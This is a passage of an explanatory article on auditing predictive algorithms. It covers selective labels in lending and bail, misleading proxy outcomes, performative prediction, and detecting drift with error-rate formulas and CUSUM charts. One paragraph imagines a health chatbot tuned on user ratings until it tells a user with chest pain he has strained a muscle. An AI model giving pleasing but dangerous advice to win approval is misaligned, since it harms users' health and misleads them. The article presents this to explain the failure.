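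The lender gets this information by losing money on the exceptions. If a default costs it 5,000 euros and a repaid loan earns it 800, the four defaults among the 20 loans cost 20,000 euros and the 16 repaid loans earn 12,800. The net cost is 7,200 euros, or 360 per loan, so the lender might go on refusing such applicants even though four in five would repay. Refusing an applicant who would have repaid is a mistake about that applicant, but it can still be part of a profitable policy.

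The lender has to choose the exceptions at random. If an officer picks the 20 refused applicants who seem most reliable, the lender will learn little about the rest. If the lender only wants to know whether to lower its cutoff slightly, it can restrict the lottery to applicants just below the cutoff. This costs less because fewer of them are likely to default, but the lender still won't know how applicants far below the cutoff would turn out.

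### Comparing lenient and strict judges

In American bail cases, a judge decides whether a defendant waits for trial at home or in jail. If the judge chooses jail, the court never finds out whether the defendant would have failed to appear. A court can hardly release defendants at random to find out, but it may be able to use the differences in leniency among its judges instead. *The Selective Labels Problem* (Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2017) develops a method for doing this.

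Suppose, with invented numbers, that a court randomly assigns 1,000 defendants to a lenient judge and 1,000 to a strict one. The lenient judge releases 900, of whom 90 fail to appear, and the strict judge releases 700, of whom 60 fail to appear. Researchers use the algorithm to rank the lenient judge's 900 defendants by risk and remove the 200 riskiest. Since all 900 went free, the researchers know what happened to the 700 who remain. If only 45 of these fail to appear, the algorithm does better than the strict judge at the same release rate. Lakkaraju and colleagues call this method contraction, because it shrinks the group that the lenient judge released.

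Contraction puts nobody at additional risk, but it requires judges who differ in strictness and receive similar cases. It also tests only how well the algorithm chooses more defendants to detain from those the lenient judge released. Nobody knows how the 100 defendants she detained would have behaved, so the method cannot show whether an algorithm would be right to release them. Missing outcomes also make human judgment harder to assess. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, had to develop new methods to deal with them before they could report that 90 per cent of the judges they studied did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it.

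For some defendants, every judge makes the same decision. De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova (2018), in *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency*, mention that defendants in New Hampshire may be ineligible for release if arrested for murder. Statisticians often correct for missing outcomes by giving more weight to the recorded cases that resemble the missing ones. For example, if judges release one in ten defendants of some type, each released defendant counts ten times. But if judges never release anyone of that type, there are no recorded outcomes to weight. An algorithm can then only extrapolate from other types of defendant, and may well be wrong.

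De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest using the experts' agreement in place of the missing outcomes. They tried this on calls to a child maltreatment hotline in Allegheny County, where workers decide which reports to investigate. They trained one model to predict the workers' decisions. If it gave a report less than a 5 per cent chance of investigation, they assumed the workers were right to dismiss it and recorded it as a case in which the county did not remove the child from the home. Then they trained a second model on these cases and the investigated ones.

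This made little difference in the real data, because there were few reports that the workers could be relied on to dismiss. The researchers also created an artificial version of the data in which the confident dismissals were always correct. In that version, a model trained only on investigated reports failed to recognise many of the harmless ones, and testing it only on investigated reports did not reveal the failure. The method assumes that the workers are right when they agree, so if they all dismiss a certain kind of report because they share a prejudice, the model will learn that prejudice.

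### How selective testing can reverse a prediction

Besides making the error rate uncertain, missing outcomes can lead an algorithm to learn something close to the opposite of the truth. Schubert, Håkansson and Obermeyer (2026), in *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels*, studied this with models that read electrocardiograms (ECGs), recordings of the heart's electrical activity, to find patients whose hearts suddenly lack blood. Doctors confirm the diagnosis by catheterisation, an invasive procedure that shows whether the coronary arteries are blocked, but they order it only for patients they are worried about.

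Some forms of the disease leave clear traces on an ECG and others may leave none. Suppose 1,000 emergency patients have a normal ECG and 50 of them have the disease. Doctors rely on symptoms and blood tests, and catheterise 90 of the 1,000, including 40 with the disease. Another 1,000 patients have an abnormal ECG and 150 of them have the disease. An abnormal ECG is a reason for the procedure, so doctors catheterise 900 of this group, including 145 with the disease.

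| | Share with the disease, all patients | Among catheterised patients | Among untested patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal ECG | 5% | 44% (40 of 90) | 1% (10 of 910) |
| Abnormal ECG | 15% | 16% (145 of 900) | 5% (5 of 100) |

A model trained on the catheterised patients learns that a normal ECG indicates higher risk than an abnormal one. This is true of those patients, because doctors sent someone with a normal ECG for the procedure only if they had another reason to suspect disease. That reason isn't in the model's data. When a hospital uses the model on patients who haven't yet been catheterised, it wrongly ranks those with normal ECGs as higher risk.

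Schubert and colleagues found such reversals in data from an American emergency department. They further trained three existing ECG models on catheterised patients to predict who would receive a stent or bypass surgery within ten days. They measured performance by AUROC, the chance that a model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen patient with the outcome than to one without it. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing. The models' AUROCs were between 0.740 and 0.770 on catheterised patients. On patients who had had neither catheterisation nor a stress test, they were between 0.381 and 0.478, so the models tended to rank those at higher risk below those at lower risk.

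The two figures measure different outcomes. Untested patients have no record of blocked arteries, so the researchers used serious cardiac events and deaths within 30 days, which can have causes other than blocked arteries. A drop in performance could therefore come from the change of outcome. To check this, the researchers trained more models, each to recognise a different form of the disease, on about 13,600 catheterised patients from Chongqing, and applied them all to the same American patients.

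| What the model learned to recognise | AUROC, catheterised patients | AUROC, untested patients |
|---|---|---|
| Heart attack with a fully or almost fully blocked artery | 0.636 | 0.709 |
| Heart attack with a characteristic ECG pattern | 0.638 | 0.693 |
| Heart attack without that pattern | 0.626 | 0.680 |
| Unstable angina, which can occur with a normal ECG | 0.486 | 0.310 |
| Either kind of heart attack or unstable angina | 0.687 | 0.517 |

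Three of the models did well on the untested patients, so an ECG can predict the 30-day outcome. The model for unstable angina ranked patients backwards. Serious events occurred in 34.3 per cent of patients in its lowest-scoring tenth and 5.7 per cent of those in its highest. The model for all forms together did best of the five on catheterised patients, so anyone choosing by performance on patients with a confirmed diagnosis would have picked it, but it was almost useless on untested patients.

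One result fits the explanation less well. Heart attacks without the characteristic pattern can also occur with a normal ECG, yet the model for them kept most of its accuracy. Forms of the disease evidently differ in how clearly they show on an ECG, and it may be hard to tell in advance which models will fail.

The researchers also used a simulation to test whether reweighting could prevent the reversal. It did so only when the weights took account of the doctors' other information as well as the model's inputs, and a hospital can calculate such weights only if it has recorded whatever made the doctors suspicious. Schubert and colleagues therefore recommend training a model on forms of the disease that can be detected from its inputs, and testing it on patients outside the group that doctors chose to test. A model trained this way covers less of the disease. For example, one trained to detect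 blocked arteries will not detect unstable angina, so the hospital still needs another way of finding it.

### Records of the wrong outcome

Even if every case has a recorded outcome, it may be the wrong outcome. A school wants to know which applicants will do well, and a county wants to know which children are in danger, but their records don't contain these outcomes. They use a proxy outcome instead, a measurable quantity that stands in for the one that matters. Guerdan, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Ground(less) Truth*, describe two steps in developing a predictive algorithm, choosing a proxy and then training a model to predict it. Developers can check the second step by comparing predictions with records they have set aside. They cannot check the first step this way, because the outcome they want to predict is not in any record.

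In the best-known example, some American health systems offer extra help to patients with complex needs, and an algorithm selected the patients by predicting what their care would cost. *Leveraging Expert Consistency to Improve Algorithmic Decision Support* (De-Arteaga, Jeanselme and colleagues, 2021) cites a 2019 study by Obermeyer and colleagues, which showed that selecting patients this way could worsen racial disparities. Black patients in the United States often incur considerably lower costs than white patients with similar needs, so an algorithm that predicts cost may give a healthier white patient priority over a sicker Black one.

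A health system that compared predicted with actual costs would not have noticed the problem. Suppose two patients are equally ill, but one sees specialists regularly and costs $9,000 a year, while the other has trouble getting appointments and costs $6,000. A model that predicts both amounts exactly still ranks the first patient higher. The health system promptly receives bills for every patient, and each one seems to confirm that the model works.

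Guerdan and colleagues recommend a thought experiment, the oracle test, that can expose such a proxy before anyone builds a model. The developers imagine an algorithm that predicts the proxy perfectly and ask what would still worry them. At the health system, someone might have objected that even perfectly predicting next year's bills would not show who was ill. The test takes an afternoon's discussion, but developers can only use it to find problems that somebody in the room thinks of.

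One such problem in child welfare involves children whom an agency helps at home. De-Arteaga and colleagues describe hotline algorithms that estimate the chance that the authorities will place a child in foster care. Foster care does indicate danger, but an agency can also reduce the danger without separating the family, and in the records such a case looks the same as one in which the child was never at risk. If hotline workers adopt the algorithm's criterion, they may stop investigating families they could have helped this way, and families may come to see the agency as an adversary.

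Using several proxies gives some protection. A county might train a model to predict foster placement and then check whether it also predicts later reports and hospital admissions. If it does well on all three, the outcomes may share a cause. That cause may be danger to the child, but it may also be frequent contact with public services, which gives officials more opportunities to notice a family and could raise both placements and later reports.

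*Falsifying Discriminant Validity of Predictive Algorithms* (Coston, 2026) presents a statistical test of whether an algorithm predicts something it should not. Coston's main example is a model trained to use law students' admission test scores and undergraduate grades to predict whether their first-year grades will be above the median. She measured how well the model's scores separated students by other characteristics.

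| Outcome | AUROC of the model's score |
|---|---|
| First-year grades | 0.63 |
| Grades at graduation | 0.65 |
| Passing the bar exam | 0.76 |
| Race (white or non-white) | 0.89 |
| Gender | 0.50 |

The developers did not give the model the students' race, but it still separated them by race far better than by the grades it was supposed to predict. Some link with race is to be expected because unequal schooling affects both test scores and grades. Coston therefore allows a score to carry some information about race, but requires that it predict the legitimate outcomes better than it predicts race.

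Her test converts the model's score for each outcome into a probability, using data set aside for the purpose. It then calculates how far off that probability was for each student and ranks the outcomes from best to worst predicted. The model passes if race generally ranks worse than the legitimate outcomes, by more than chance would explain. The law-school model passed for gender but failed for race, because race was the best-predicted outcome for 91 per cent of students. A version trained specifically to hide race also failed.

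However, there is reason to doubt the ranking for race. In these data, 93 per cent of the students are white. Someone who knew only that figure could give every student a 93 per cent chance of being white and would usually be close to the truth. Half the students have above-median grades, so the same approach would give every student a 50 per cent chance of having them, which is never close. On the test's measure of error, the average would be about 0.25 for race and 0.69 for grades. Race would therefore rank ahead of grades for most students even if the score revealed nothing about race. The AUROC does not have this bias, so 0.89 against 0.63 is stronger evidence that the original model has a problem. It is less clear that the version trained to hide race has one.

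Coston treats a failure to pass the test as inconclusive, since too little data can also cause it. She applied the test to COMPAS, a commercial score that American courts use to assess the risk of reoffending, and could not establish that it predicts new arrests better than it predicts whether a defendant is under 25. A pass would also have been limited evidence that COMPAS predicts reoffending, because arrests are a poor measure of crime. Many crimes go undetected, and the police arrest some groups more readily than others.

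### Why quick proxies crowd out slow outcomes

A proxy can gain influence simply because it is available sooner than the outcome it stands for. Suppose users of a company's health chatbot rate each answer within seconds, but the company would need months to find out whether the advice helped them, and in most cases never will. Each week the developers try a change and keep it if ratings go up. Over a year, they make 52 decisions based on ratings and perhaps one informed by a study of users' health, even if nobody at the company believes that ratings matter more than health.

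At first, the ratings may be a good guide, because users dislike answers that are confusing or miss the point. Once the developers have fixed those, the easiest way to raise the ratings further may be to make the answers more pleasant. A user with chest pain may well prefer being told he has strained a muscle to being told he should go to hospital. The same can happen with clicks, which measure whether a headline attracted readers but not whether the article was true. So a proxy that tracked the real outcome at first can stop tracking it after a year of changes designed to raise the proxy.

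To estimate the real error rate, the company could ask a doctor to review a random sample of 200 conversations, whatever the users thought of them. If she finds dangerous advice in 12, the estimated rate is 6 per cent, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from about 3 to 10 per cent. At 15 minutes per conversation, the review would take her 50 hours. It would reveal a large increase in dangerous advice, but not a small one.

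Audits can also correct a flawed proxy in public administration. Coston describes how the British Department for Work and Pensions trained an algorithm to detect benefit fraud using claims that contained an inaccuracy. Some inaccuracies are honest errors, so the algorithm learned to find people who have trouble with forms as well as people who cheat. Investigators could check a random sample of all claims and establish whether each claimant intended to deceive. But if 2 per cent of claims are fraudulent, a sample of 500 will contain about 10 frauds, and the department will have to investigate about 490 people who committed no fraud to find them.

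An audit works only if careful investigation can reveal the truth. Guerdan and colleagues distinguish decisions by whether they affect the outcome. The department's decision does not change whether a claim was fraudulent, so an investigator can establish that afterwards. But a refused applicant never gets the loan, so studying her file cannot show whether she would have repaid it. To find out, the lender has to lend to some randomly chosen applicants it would otherwise refuse.

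### When acting on a prediction changes the outcome

People usually ask for a prediction so they can act on it, and their actions can make a correct prediction look wrong. Suppose a hospital's algorithm flags 100 discharged patients, estimating that each has a 40 per cent risk of being readmitted within a month. Nurses visit them all at home, and only 10 are readmitted. If the estimate was right, the visits prevented about 30 readmissions, but the records show the other 90 patients as false alarms.

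The hospital may then do harm by retraining the algorithm on these records. The new version learns that patients of this kind rarely return, so it stops flagging them. The nurses then stop visiting, and the readmissions start again. Guerdan and colleagues cite earlier work which found that models trained on such records systematically underestimate the risk of the people the intervention would help most.

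A wrong prediction can also bring about the outcome that makes it look right. Say an algorithm gives 50 comatose patients less than a 5 per cent chance of recovery, so their doctors withdraw life support and all 50 die. Suppose 10 of them would have recovered with further treatment. The true recovery rate was then 20 per cent and the algorithm was badly wrong, but the records contain 50 predictions of death and 50 deaths. Like the typhoid doctor who infected his own patients, the hospital would see no sign of a problem. A milder version can occur in lending. If a bank charges an applicant more interest because her score is low, the higher payments may make her default.

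Retraining on recent data does not necessarily help. Researchers study this under the name performative prediction, in a framework that Perdomo and colleagues introduced. After each round, the institution sees how people responded to its current model and fits a new model to the result. Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026), in *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels*, restate the condition under which this process settles down. Let *ε* measure how strongly the population shifts when the model changes, *β* how strongly a shift in the data changes the slope of the model's loss, and *γ* how sharply the loss curves upwards away from its lowest point. Each round of retraining multiplies the distance between any two starting models by at most

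*ε* × *β* / *γ*.

If this number is below 1, the models converge on a single stable one. At 0.5, for example, the distance at least halves each time.

A stable model is the best predictor for the population it has produced, but it can still be a bad model to use. An algorithm that causes the deaths of comatose patients by predicting them may be perfectly stable, because new records give the hospital no reason to change it. Perdomo's framework therefore has a separate term, "performatively optimal", for the model that performs best once its own effects on people are taken into account. Even that model may be undesirable if performance is measured by predictive accuracy, because a model can be accurate by causing the outcomes it predicts.

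The convergence result also assumes that the institution sees the outcome for everyone. Valdrighi and colleagues show what can happen if it sees outcomes only for the people it accepted. In lending terms, their example has applicants who would all repay, 90 per cent of them self-employed and 10 per cent salaried. The model can raise one group's score only by lowering the other's by the same amount. It starts with a slight preference for salaried applicants and accepts only them. They all repay, so when the lender retrains the model on their loans, their score rises as far as it can and the self-employed applicants' score falls just as far. Trained on everyone's outcomes, the model would have given both groups the same score.

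Nobody in this example changes their behaviour in response to the model, so the error comes entirely from the missing outcomes. A lender facing both missing outcomes and changed behaviour would have trouble separating their effects. If defaults fall after an update, the model may be selecting better borrowers, or its decisions may have changed who applies and how well they can repay.

Valdrighi and colleagues propose retraining on all applicants, using recorded outcomes for those accepted and pessimistic assumptions for those refused. The lender specifies the lowest and highest plausible chance of repayment for each kind of refused applicant, and the method guards against the worst case within that range. In one round of retraining, the maximum difference between the result and what full information would have produced is proportional to the share of applicants refused times the average width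 of their ranges. If the lender knows nothing about refused applicants, the range is 0 to 100 per cent. Narrowing it to 60 to 90 per cent for all of them reduces the maximum difference by 70 per cent.

In a simulated lending market, this worked nearly as well as retraining with complete outcomes. However, the lender must supply the ranges, and the guarantee fails if they are wrong. The 20 random loans described earlier would not be enough, because they estimate the average for all refused applicants and give little information about any particular kind of applicant. More random exceptions would help, and earlier loans could too if the relation between applicants' characteristics and repayment changes only gradually.

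To measure a prediction's effect on people, and not just its accuracy, an institution has to compare people who were subject to it with similar people who were not. In *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems*, Liu, Raji and colleagues (2025) argue that introducing a predictive algorithm is a change of policy, and that institutions should evaluate it as one. Simple before-and-after comparisons are unreliable. After New Jersey introduced an algorithm for bail decisions in 2017, the number of people in jail awaiting trial fell sharply, but Liu, Raji and colleagues warn that the effects of such tools are hard to separate from those of wider reforms made at the same time.

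A randomised trial avoids this problem. In a six-year trial at Georgia State University, an advising programme that uses student data raised graduation rates by 7 percentage points. An observational study of Wisconsin's system for predicting which pupils will drop out suggested little or no effect. Both studies measured the effects of whole programmes, so they do not show how much the predictions contributed. In another trial, researchers randomly gave some caseworkers access to a tool that recommended programmes for jobseekers, but the caseworkers largely ignored it, so the trial provides little evidence of whether the recommendations were good.

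A trial requires less sacrifice when help is scarce. If a hospital has enough nurses to visit only half of the patients its algorithm flags, it can choose that half at random and compare the two groups without reducing the number of visits, though it can't then reserve the visits for the patients with the highest scores. If it has enough nurses for everyone, it must leave some patients without a visit to learn what the visits achieve. For comatose patients, a trial could mean continuing treatment for some who the algorithm predicts won't recover. This is expensive and may distress their families, but it is the only way to find out whether any of them would have recovered.

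## How long would a fault take to show?

If a hospital checks every recommendation from a new algorithm for six weeks and finds no mistakes, whether it is reasonable to stop checking depends on how many cases the staff have checked. If the algorithm is wrong in a share *p* of cases, the chance of finding no mistakes in *n* cases is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. At an error rate of 1 per cent, the chance of finding none in 300 cases is about 5 per cent, so such a run is fairly strong evidence that the true rate is below 1 per cent.

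Finding no mistakes in *n* checked cases puts the error rate below about 3/*n* with 95 per cent confidence, which statisticians call the rule of three. To claim an error rate below 1 in 10,000, the hospital would need 30,000 cases with no mistakes. A single mistake among the 300 cases raises the upper limit from 1 per cent to about 1.6 per cent. A precise claim also takes many checks when mistakes are common. *How many to sample?*, a guide to monitoring animal welfare, calculates that if 5 per cent of animals have a bad outcome, an inspector must examine 1,564 animals to expect to show, with 95 per cent confidence, that the rate is below 6 per cent.

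Drug-safety staff use the rule when a trial finds no cases of a suspected side effect, as *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* explains. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* adds that one should ask how thoroughly the researchers looked. The hospital can account for this by dividing the upper limit by *d*, the share of mistakes its reviewers recognise, which gives 3/(*n* × *d*). If a reviewer who catches four mistakes in five finds none in 300 cases, the upper limit is 1.25 per cent rather than 1 per cent.

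### The time to detect a deterioration

The rule of three assumes a constant error rate. But patients and borrowers change, and an algorithm's error rate can change with them after its developers have tested it. Engineers call this drift. The time until an institution can detect it is

*T* = *D* + *n* / (*v* × *q*).

Here *D* is the feedback delay in weeks, *n* is the number of recorded outcomes needed to tell the new error rate from the old one, *v* is the number of cases per week, and *q* is the share of cases with a recorded outcome. If the error rate has risen from *p*₀ to *p*₁, the algorithm makes *v* × *T* × (*p*₁ − *p*₀) extra mistakes before the fault shows.

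The value of *n* depends on how sure the institution wants to be. A common choice is to accept a 5 per cent chance of a false alarm if nothing has changed and to demand an 80 per cent chance of noticing if the rate has really risen. The standard approximation is then

*n* = [(1.645 × √(*p*₀(1 − *p*₀)) + 0.842 × √(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁))) / (*p*₁ − *p*₀)]²,

where 1.645 and 0.842 are the points on the normal curve that correspond to 5 and 80 per cent. For an error rate that doubles from 2 to 4 per cent, *n* is about 391. An office that handles 50 cases a week would face these waits:

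| When outcomes arrive | Weeks to detection | Excess mistakes |
|---|---|---|
| Immediately, for every case | 8 | 8 |
| After a year, for every case | 60 | 60 |
| After a year, for one case in ten | 130 | 130 |

The two columns match because 2 per cent of 50 cases is one excess mistake a week.

These figures are optimistic. They apply if the error rate jumps at once to 4 per cent and stays there, the office knows the old rate exactly, cases are independent, and the recorded outcomes are representative of the rest. They also depend on someone starting to count on the day of the change and running a single test after 391 outcomes. Even then, the test would miss one fault in five. After a fault is detected, the mistakes continue until somebody corrects it.

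A mild deterioration can do more damage than a severe one before anyone detects it. If the error rate rises from 2 to 3 per cent, *n* grows to about 1,400, because a rise half as large is much harder to distinguish from chance. If outcomes were known immediately, the office would need 28 weeks to detect the fault and would make 14 excess mistakes in that time, compared with 8 for the larger fault.

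The number of excess mistakes also depends on the institution's size. A firm with 5,000 cases a week and immediate outcomes collects the 391 it needs in less than a day and, like the small office, makes about 8 excess mistakes. But with a year's delay it makes about 5,200, because it puts a hundred times as many people through the faulty system as the small office does while it waits. Although more cases and better records shorten the counting, *T* can't be shorter than *D*. Drift can therefore cause more mistakes at a large lender with slow outcomes than at a small one, even though the large lender has far more data.

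### Running totals and false alarms

In practice nobody knows when a fault will begin, so the office has to keep testing. Suppose it tests each week's cases separately and accepts a 5 per cent chance of a false alarm each time. Over a year, the chance of at least one false alarm is 93 per cent. *When Your Model Stops Working* (2026) explains that ordinary tests assume a sample size fixed in advance, and that many firms violate this assumption when they monitor their models. In the simulations of *Monitoring Machine Learning Models* (2023), repeated tests without a correction gave false alarms far more often than the intended 5 per cent, while schemes based on cumulative sums kept close to it.

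The Cambridge statistician E. S. Page proposed the cumulative-sum chart, or CUSUM, for industrial quality control in 1954. The office could use one to keep a running total that starts at zero and never falls below it. Each mistake adds 1 and each correct decision subtracts 0.03. At an error rate of 2 per cent, 100 cases contain about 2 mistakes and 98 correct decisions, which move the total by 2 − 2.94 = −0.94, so it stays near zero. At 4 per cent, they move it by 4 − 2.88 = +1.12, so it climbs. An alarm goes off when the total reaches a set threshold.

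The weights reflect how strongly each result points to the higher rate. A mistake is twice as likely at an error rate of 4 per cent as at 2 per cent, while a correct decision is only slightly less likely, so it takes about 34 correct decisions to cancel one mistake. Without the floor at zero, years of good performance could push the running total so low that it would hide a new fault.

The office must still choose the threshold. With 50 cases a week and immediate outcomes, approximate averages are as follows.

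| Threshold | Time between false alarms | Time to detect a doubling |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 5 months | 4 weeks |
| 5 | 2 years | 7 weeks |
| 7 | 10 years | 10 weeks |

Raising the threshold by 2 cuts the rate of false alarms by more than three-quarters but delays a true alarm by about three weeks. The delay is often worth accepting, because false alarms take up staff time. *When Drift Detectors cry Wolf* (2026) also warns that engineers who receive too many start to ignore or disable the monitor. In its simulated 30-day cycles, one popular measure of drift gave frequent false alarms when batches contained fewer than about 200 cases. A standard correction for repeated testing reduced false alarms considerably, but often made the detectors less sensitive.

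A monitor with a strict threshold can also raise the alarm too late or not at all. *KAISEN* (2026) tested CUSUM thresholds in 48 runs on clinical risk models, with drift introduced by the researchers. The strictest threshold produced no false alarms in one group of patients, but the paper cautions against choosing it for that reason, because a degraded model keeps scoring patients until the alarm comes. The paper also notes that the average delay covers only the runs in which the monitor detected the drift, so a strict threshold that misses some faults can look faster than it is.

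Hospitals have used similar methods to monitor people. Sequential tests weigh evidence as it accumulates. Statisticians later applied them to deaths at the Bristol hospital where too many children died after heart surgery, and to deaths among the patients of Harold Shipman, an English family doctor who murdered many of them. *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* (2026) proposes using these tests and CUSUM charts where one AI system grades the output of another. Clinicians would review a random sample of the grades, and the chart would track how often they disagreed. These reviews don't have to wait for the patient's outcome. But rising disagreement could mean that the grader, the clinical system or the mix of patients has changed, so people would have to investigate an alarm to find the cause.

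### When conditions change before the outcomes arrive

If a lender's model goes wrong at the start of a 40-week recession and outcomes take a year, the first bad outcomes arrive 12 weeks after the recession ends. Retraining the model on them would prepare it for conditions that no longer exist. Feedback can guide corrections only if conditions stay roughly the same for longer than *T*, and preferably much longer, since the lender also needs time to make the correction and benefit from it.

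Fraud detection always has this problem, because criminals deliberately change their methods. Solozobov (2026) calls the wait for outcomes a blind period in *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth*. A bank typically learns of a fraudulent card payment days or weeks later, when the customer complains. Regulated firms then need more time to test and approve a new model, so it can take six months or longer to confirm a suspected problem.

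Sometimes a change is abrupt enough to notice without a test. *Emerging algorithmic bias* reports that early in the coronavirus pandemic, one sepsis model produced 43 per cent more alerts and its users temporarily disabled it. They could see the increase without knowing any outcomes. Users would get no such warning if a model became less accurate without producing more alerts.

The algorithm may also change. If a supplier replaces its language model every two months, then by the time a new version arrives, an office with 50 cases a week will have just about enough outcomes to detect a doubling of the old version's error rate. The old version's cases without errors are weak evidence about the new one, and strictly the count for the rule of three restarts at zero.

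A much-cited study by Vela and colleagues found that performance worsened over time in 91 per cent of 128 combinations of models and datasets. *High Time for Pathology AI* rightly cautions that this figure doesn't estimate the share of deployed medical tools that will get worse. For that, researchers have to follow a particular tool in use.

### A risk score for five million veterans

The US Veterans Health Administration (VA) calculates a risk score called Care Assessment Needs for more than 5 million patients. The score estimates each patient's risk of being admitted to hospital or dying within 90 days, and ranks all patients by that risk. Several VA programmes treat the top tenth as high-risk. In *Performance Drift in a Nationally Deployed Population Health Risk Algorithm*, Kolla, Linn and colleagues (2025) recalculated the scores for each December from 2016 to 2020 and compared them with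 patients' outcomes over the following 90 days.

Of the patients flagged as high-risk, 18.3 per cent in the 2016 group went into hospital or died, compared with 14.3 per cent in the 2020 group. The researchers estimated that this drop meant 18,288 more false alarms. Among flagged patients who had received a palliative care visit, the share of false alarms rose from 61 per cent in 2018 to 69 per cent in 2020. Overall accuracy was 89.9 per cent at both the start and end of the period, and the AUROC, which measures how well the score ranks patients, remained stable, so anyone monitoring only these two figures would have missed the change.

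A fall in bad outcomes explains most of the change. The share of all patients who went into hospital or died fell from 3.8 to 3.0 per cent. Because the score ranks patients, it flags about a tenth of them however many are in danger, and it caught about 48 per cent of the bad outcomes in both years. With those two figures fixed, the fall in outcomes alone would reduce 18 per cent to about 14. The study also found that many inputs, such as office visits and telehealth use, had shifted during the pandemic, but versions of the model without those inputs drifted just as much, which fits this explanation.

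The decline may also overstate the harm. Some veterans probably avoided hospitals during the pandemic even though they needed treatment, so warnings about them would be recorded as false alarms. Although those warnings were wrong for a manager planning hospital beds, they might have been correct for a doctor looking for sick patients.

The detection formula suggests that the VA could have measured this quickly, because the feedback delay is 90 days and counting outcomes adds almost no time with over half a million flagged patients. Most of the fall already appears in the December 2019 scores, whose outcomes were complete by March 2020, but Kolla and colleagues did not publish until August 2025. VA staff may well have noticed earlier, but even when outcomes are fast and plentiful, someone still has to calculate the right figure from them.

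### Estimating performance without outcomes

Developers who can't wait for outcomes often monitor the inputs and raise an alarm if, say, applicants become younger or images darker. The review *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems* (2025) notes that such shifts may not affect performance. Newer methods try to estimate performance itself. The simplest uses the model's confidence. If a model classifies 1,000 X-rays with an average confidence of 90 per cent, about 900 classifications should be right. This works if the model is calibrated, meaning it is right nine times in ten when its confidence is 90 per cent.

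Flühmann, Bissoto and colleagues (2025), in *Label-free estimation of clinically relevant performance metrics under distribution shifts*, tested several such methods on three public collections of chest X-rays. The estimates of accuracy were off by an average of 0.7 percentage points on new images from the collection used to train the model, and by about 5 points on images from the other collections. The researchers then trained a model on images with added white bars that usually went with disease, and tested it on images where the bars were misleading. The estimates fell, but by less than the model's real performance. When they changed the share of patients with the disease, every method performed poorly.

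The VA score drifted in much the same way. Its average predicted risk was 3.7 per cent in both 2016 and 2020, while the actual rate of bad outcomes fell by a fifth. An estimate based on the score's own predictions would not have shown that fall.

Covariate shift, in which the mix of cases changes but the relation between inputs and outcomes does not, is easier to handle. Białek, Kivimäki and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Model Performance Under Covariate Shift Without Labels*, recalibrate a model's confidence by giving more weight to past cases that resemble the current ones, much as statisticians do to correct for missing outcomes. Their method estimated performance better than competing methods across more than 900 combinations of models and US census datasets. Kivimäki (2025), in *Confidence-based monitoring*, warns that the method might fail if the relation between inputs and outcomes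 changes or if new cases fall outside the range of the old ones.

Better statistical methods cannot remove the first of these limits, because a monitor without outcomes has only the inputs and the model's outputs. If a lender's young applicants have the same incomes as before but start defaulting twice as often, the inputs and outputs stay the same, so the monitor cannot detect the change. *Regime-Conditional Verification* (2026), which estimates the accuracy of safety classifiers this way, therefore treats calibration as an assumption between one fitting to labelled data and the next.

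Lafrance, Khoury and Tremblay demonstrated the problem in *Causal Parametric Drift Simulation* (2026). Their model predicts whether employees in technology firms have sought treatment for their mental health, and relies heavily on whether employees say their mental health interferes with their work. They simulated a change in which employees report as much interference as before but increasingly treat themselves instead of seeking treatment. The share of the model's positive predictions that were right fell from 78 per cent to below 70 per cent. None of the three types of input monitor they tried gave a reliable alarm. One went off repeatedly, but it also did so when the drift was still negligible.

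They also tried a monitor that used outcomes. It first raised an alarm after about ten days when outcomes were immediate, and about a week later when they were delayed by a week. With a month's delay it never raised one, partly because the simulation lasted only five weeks. Solozobov found the same pattern in about 590,000 online payments with artificially introduced drift. His indicators caught every change that affected the inputs but missed those that didn't, which are the kind a fraudster produces by imitating ordinary customers.

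Another approach is to use a substitute outcome that is available sooner. *Operationalizing Responsible AI in MLOps and ML Production* (2026) describes a system by Coombs and colleagues in which a language model extracts diagnoses from radiologists' reports. The hospital compares each diagnosis with its imaging AI's prediction, and people examine the discrepancies. The language model can misread a report, so a change in how radiologists write could look like a decline in the imaging AI's performance.

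When an expert can judge a case soon after the decision, a small random audit is often better than any of these estimates. Suppose the office with 50 cases a week and a year's delay has an expert review 20 of them, chosen at random, each week. Then *D* is close to zero and *v* × *q* is 20, so detecting the doubling takes about 20 weeks instead of 60, which prevents about 40 mistakes. The estimates can help the expert choose extra cases to review, as long as she keeps those out of the random sample.

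### Mistakes too rare to count

Monitoring works by counting mistakes, so people have to suffer some before it can detect a fault. In the example, the office detected the doubling after about 16 mistakes, 8 more than it would have expected. The same calculation gives roughly 8 excess mistakes for any doubling of a low error rate. That many extra misread invoices would do little harm, but a monitoring scheme that took 8 extra deaths to detect a fault would not be a success.

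The wait also becomes very long. Suppose an algorithm that checks prescriptions lets through a fatal dose in 1 case in 100,000, and the rate doubles. Detecting the change would take about 800,000 cases, or over 300 years at 50 cases a week. Hospitals could pool their records to detect the change sooner, but the eight additional patients would still have died. A CUSUM chart has the same limitation, because it has to accumulate mistakes.

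Counting a more frequent event that has the same causes helps. If pharmacists intercept 100 dangerous doses for every one that kills a patient, the hospital can monitor the intercepted doses. Detecting a doubling in their rate from 1 in 1,000 to 2 in 1,000 takes about 8,000 cases, which is still three years at 50 cases a week. Monitoring them protects patients only if the intercepted doses and the fatal ones come from the same kinds of error. A fault that produces only doses the pharmacists don't recognise as dangerous would leave the count unchanged.

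Developers can also look for weaknesses before launch. Lafrance and colleagues designed their simulation to do this. They gradually weakened the link between interference with work and treatment, and the model fell below their standard once the link had lost about 35 per cent of its strength. Repeating the simulation gave a range from 21 to 44 per cent, so they treat 35 per cent as a rough guide. Developers can run this test without outcomes from after launch, but they cannot learn from it how likely the change is or when it will come.

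## Do people learn from feedback when to follow the algorithm?

An institution that monitors its algorithm can count mistakes over thousands of cases, but a person who uses the algorithm usually has only her own cases to learn from, and often never finds out how they ended. Psychologists can test what difference this makes in the laboratory, where they control how good the advice is and who sees the right answers.

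### An adviser that is always wrong

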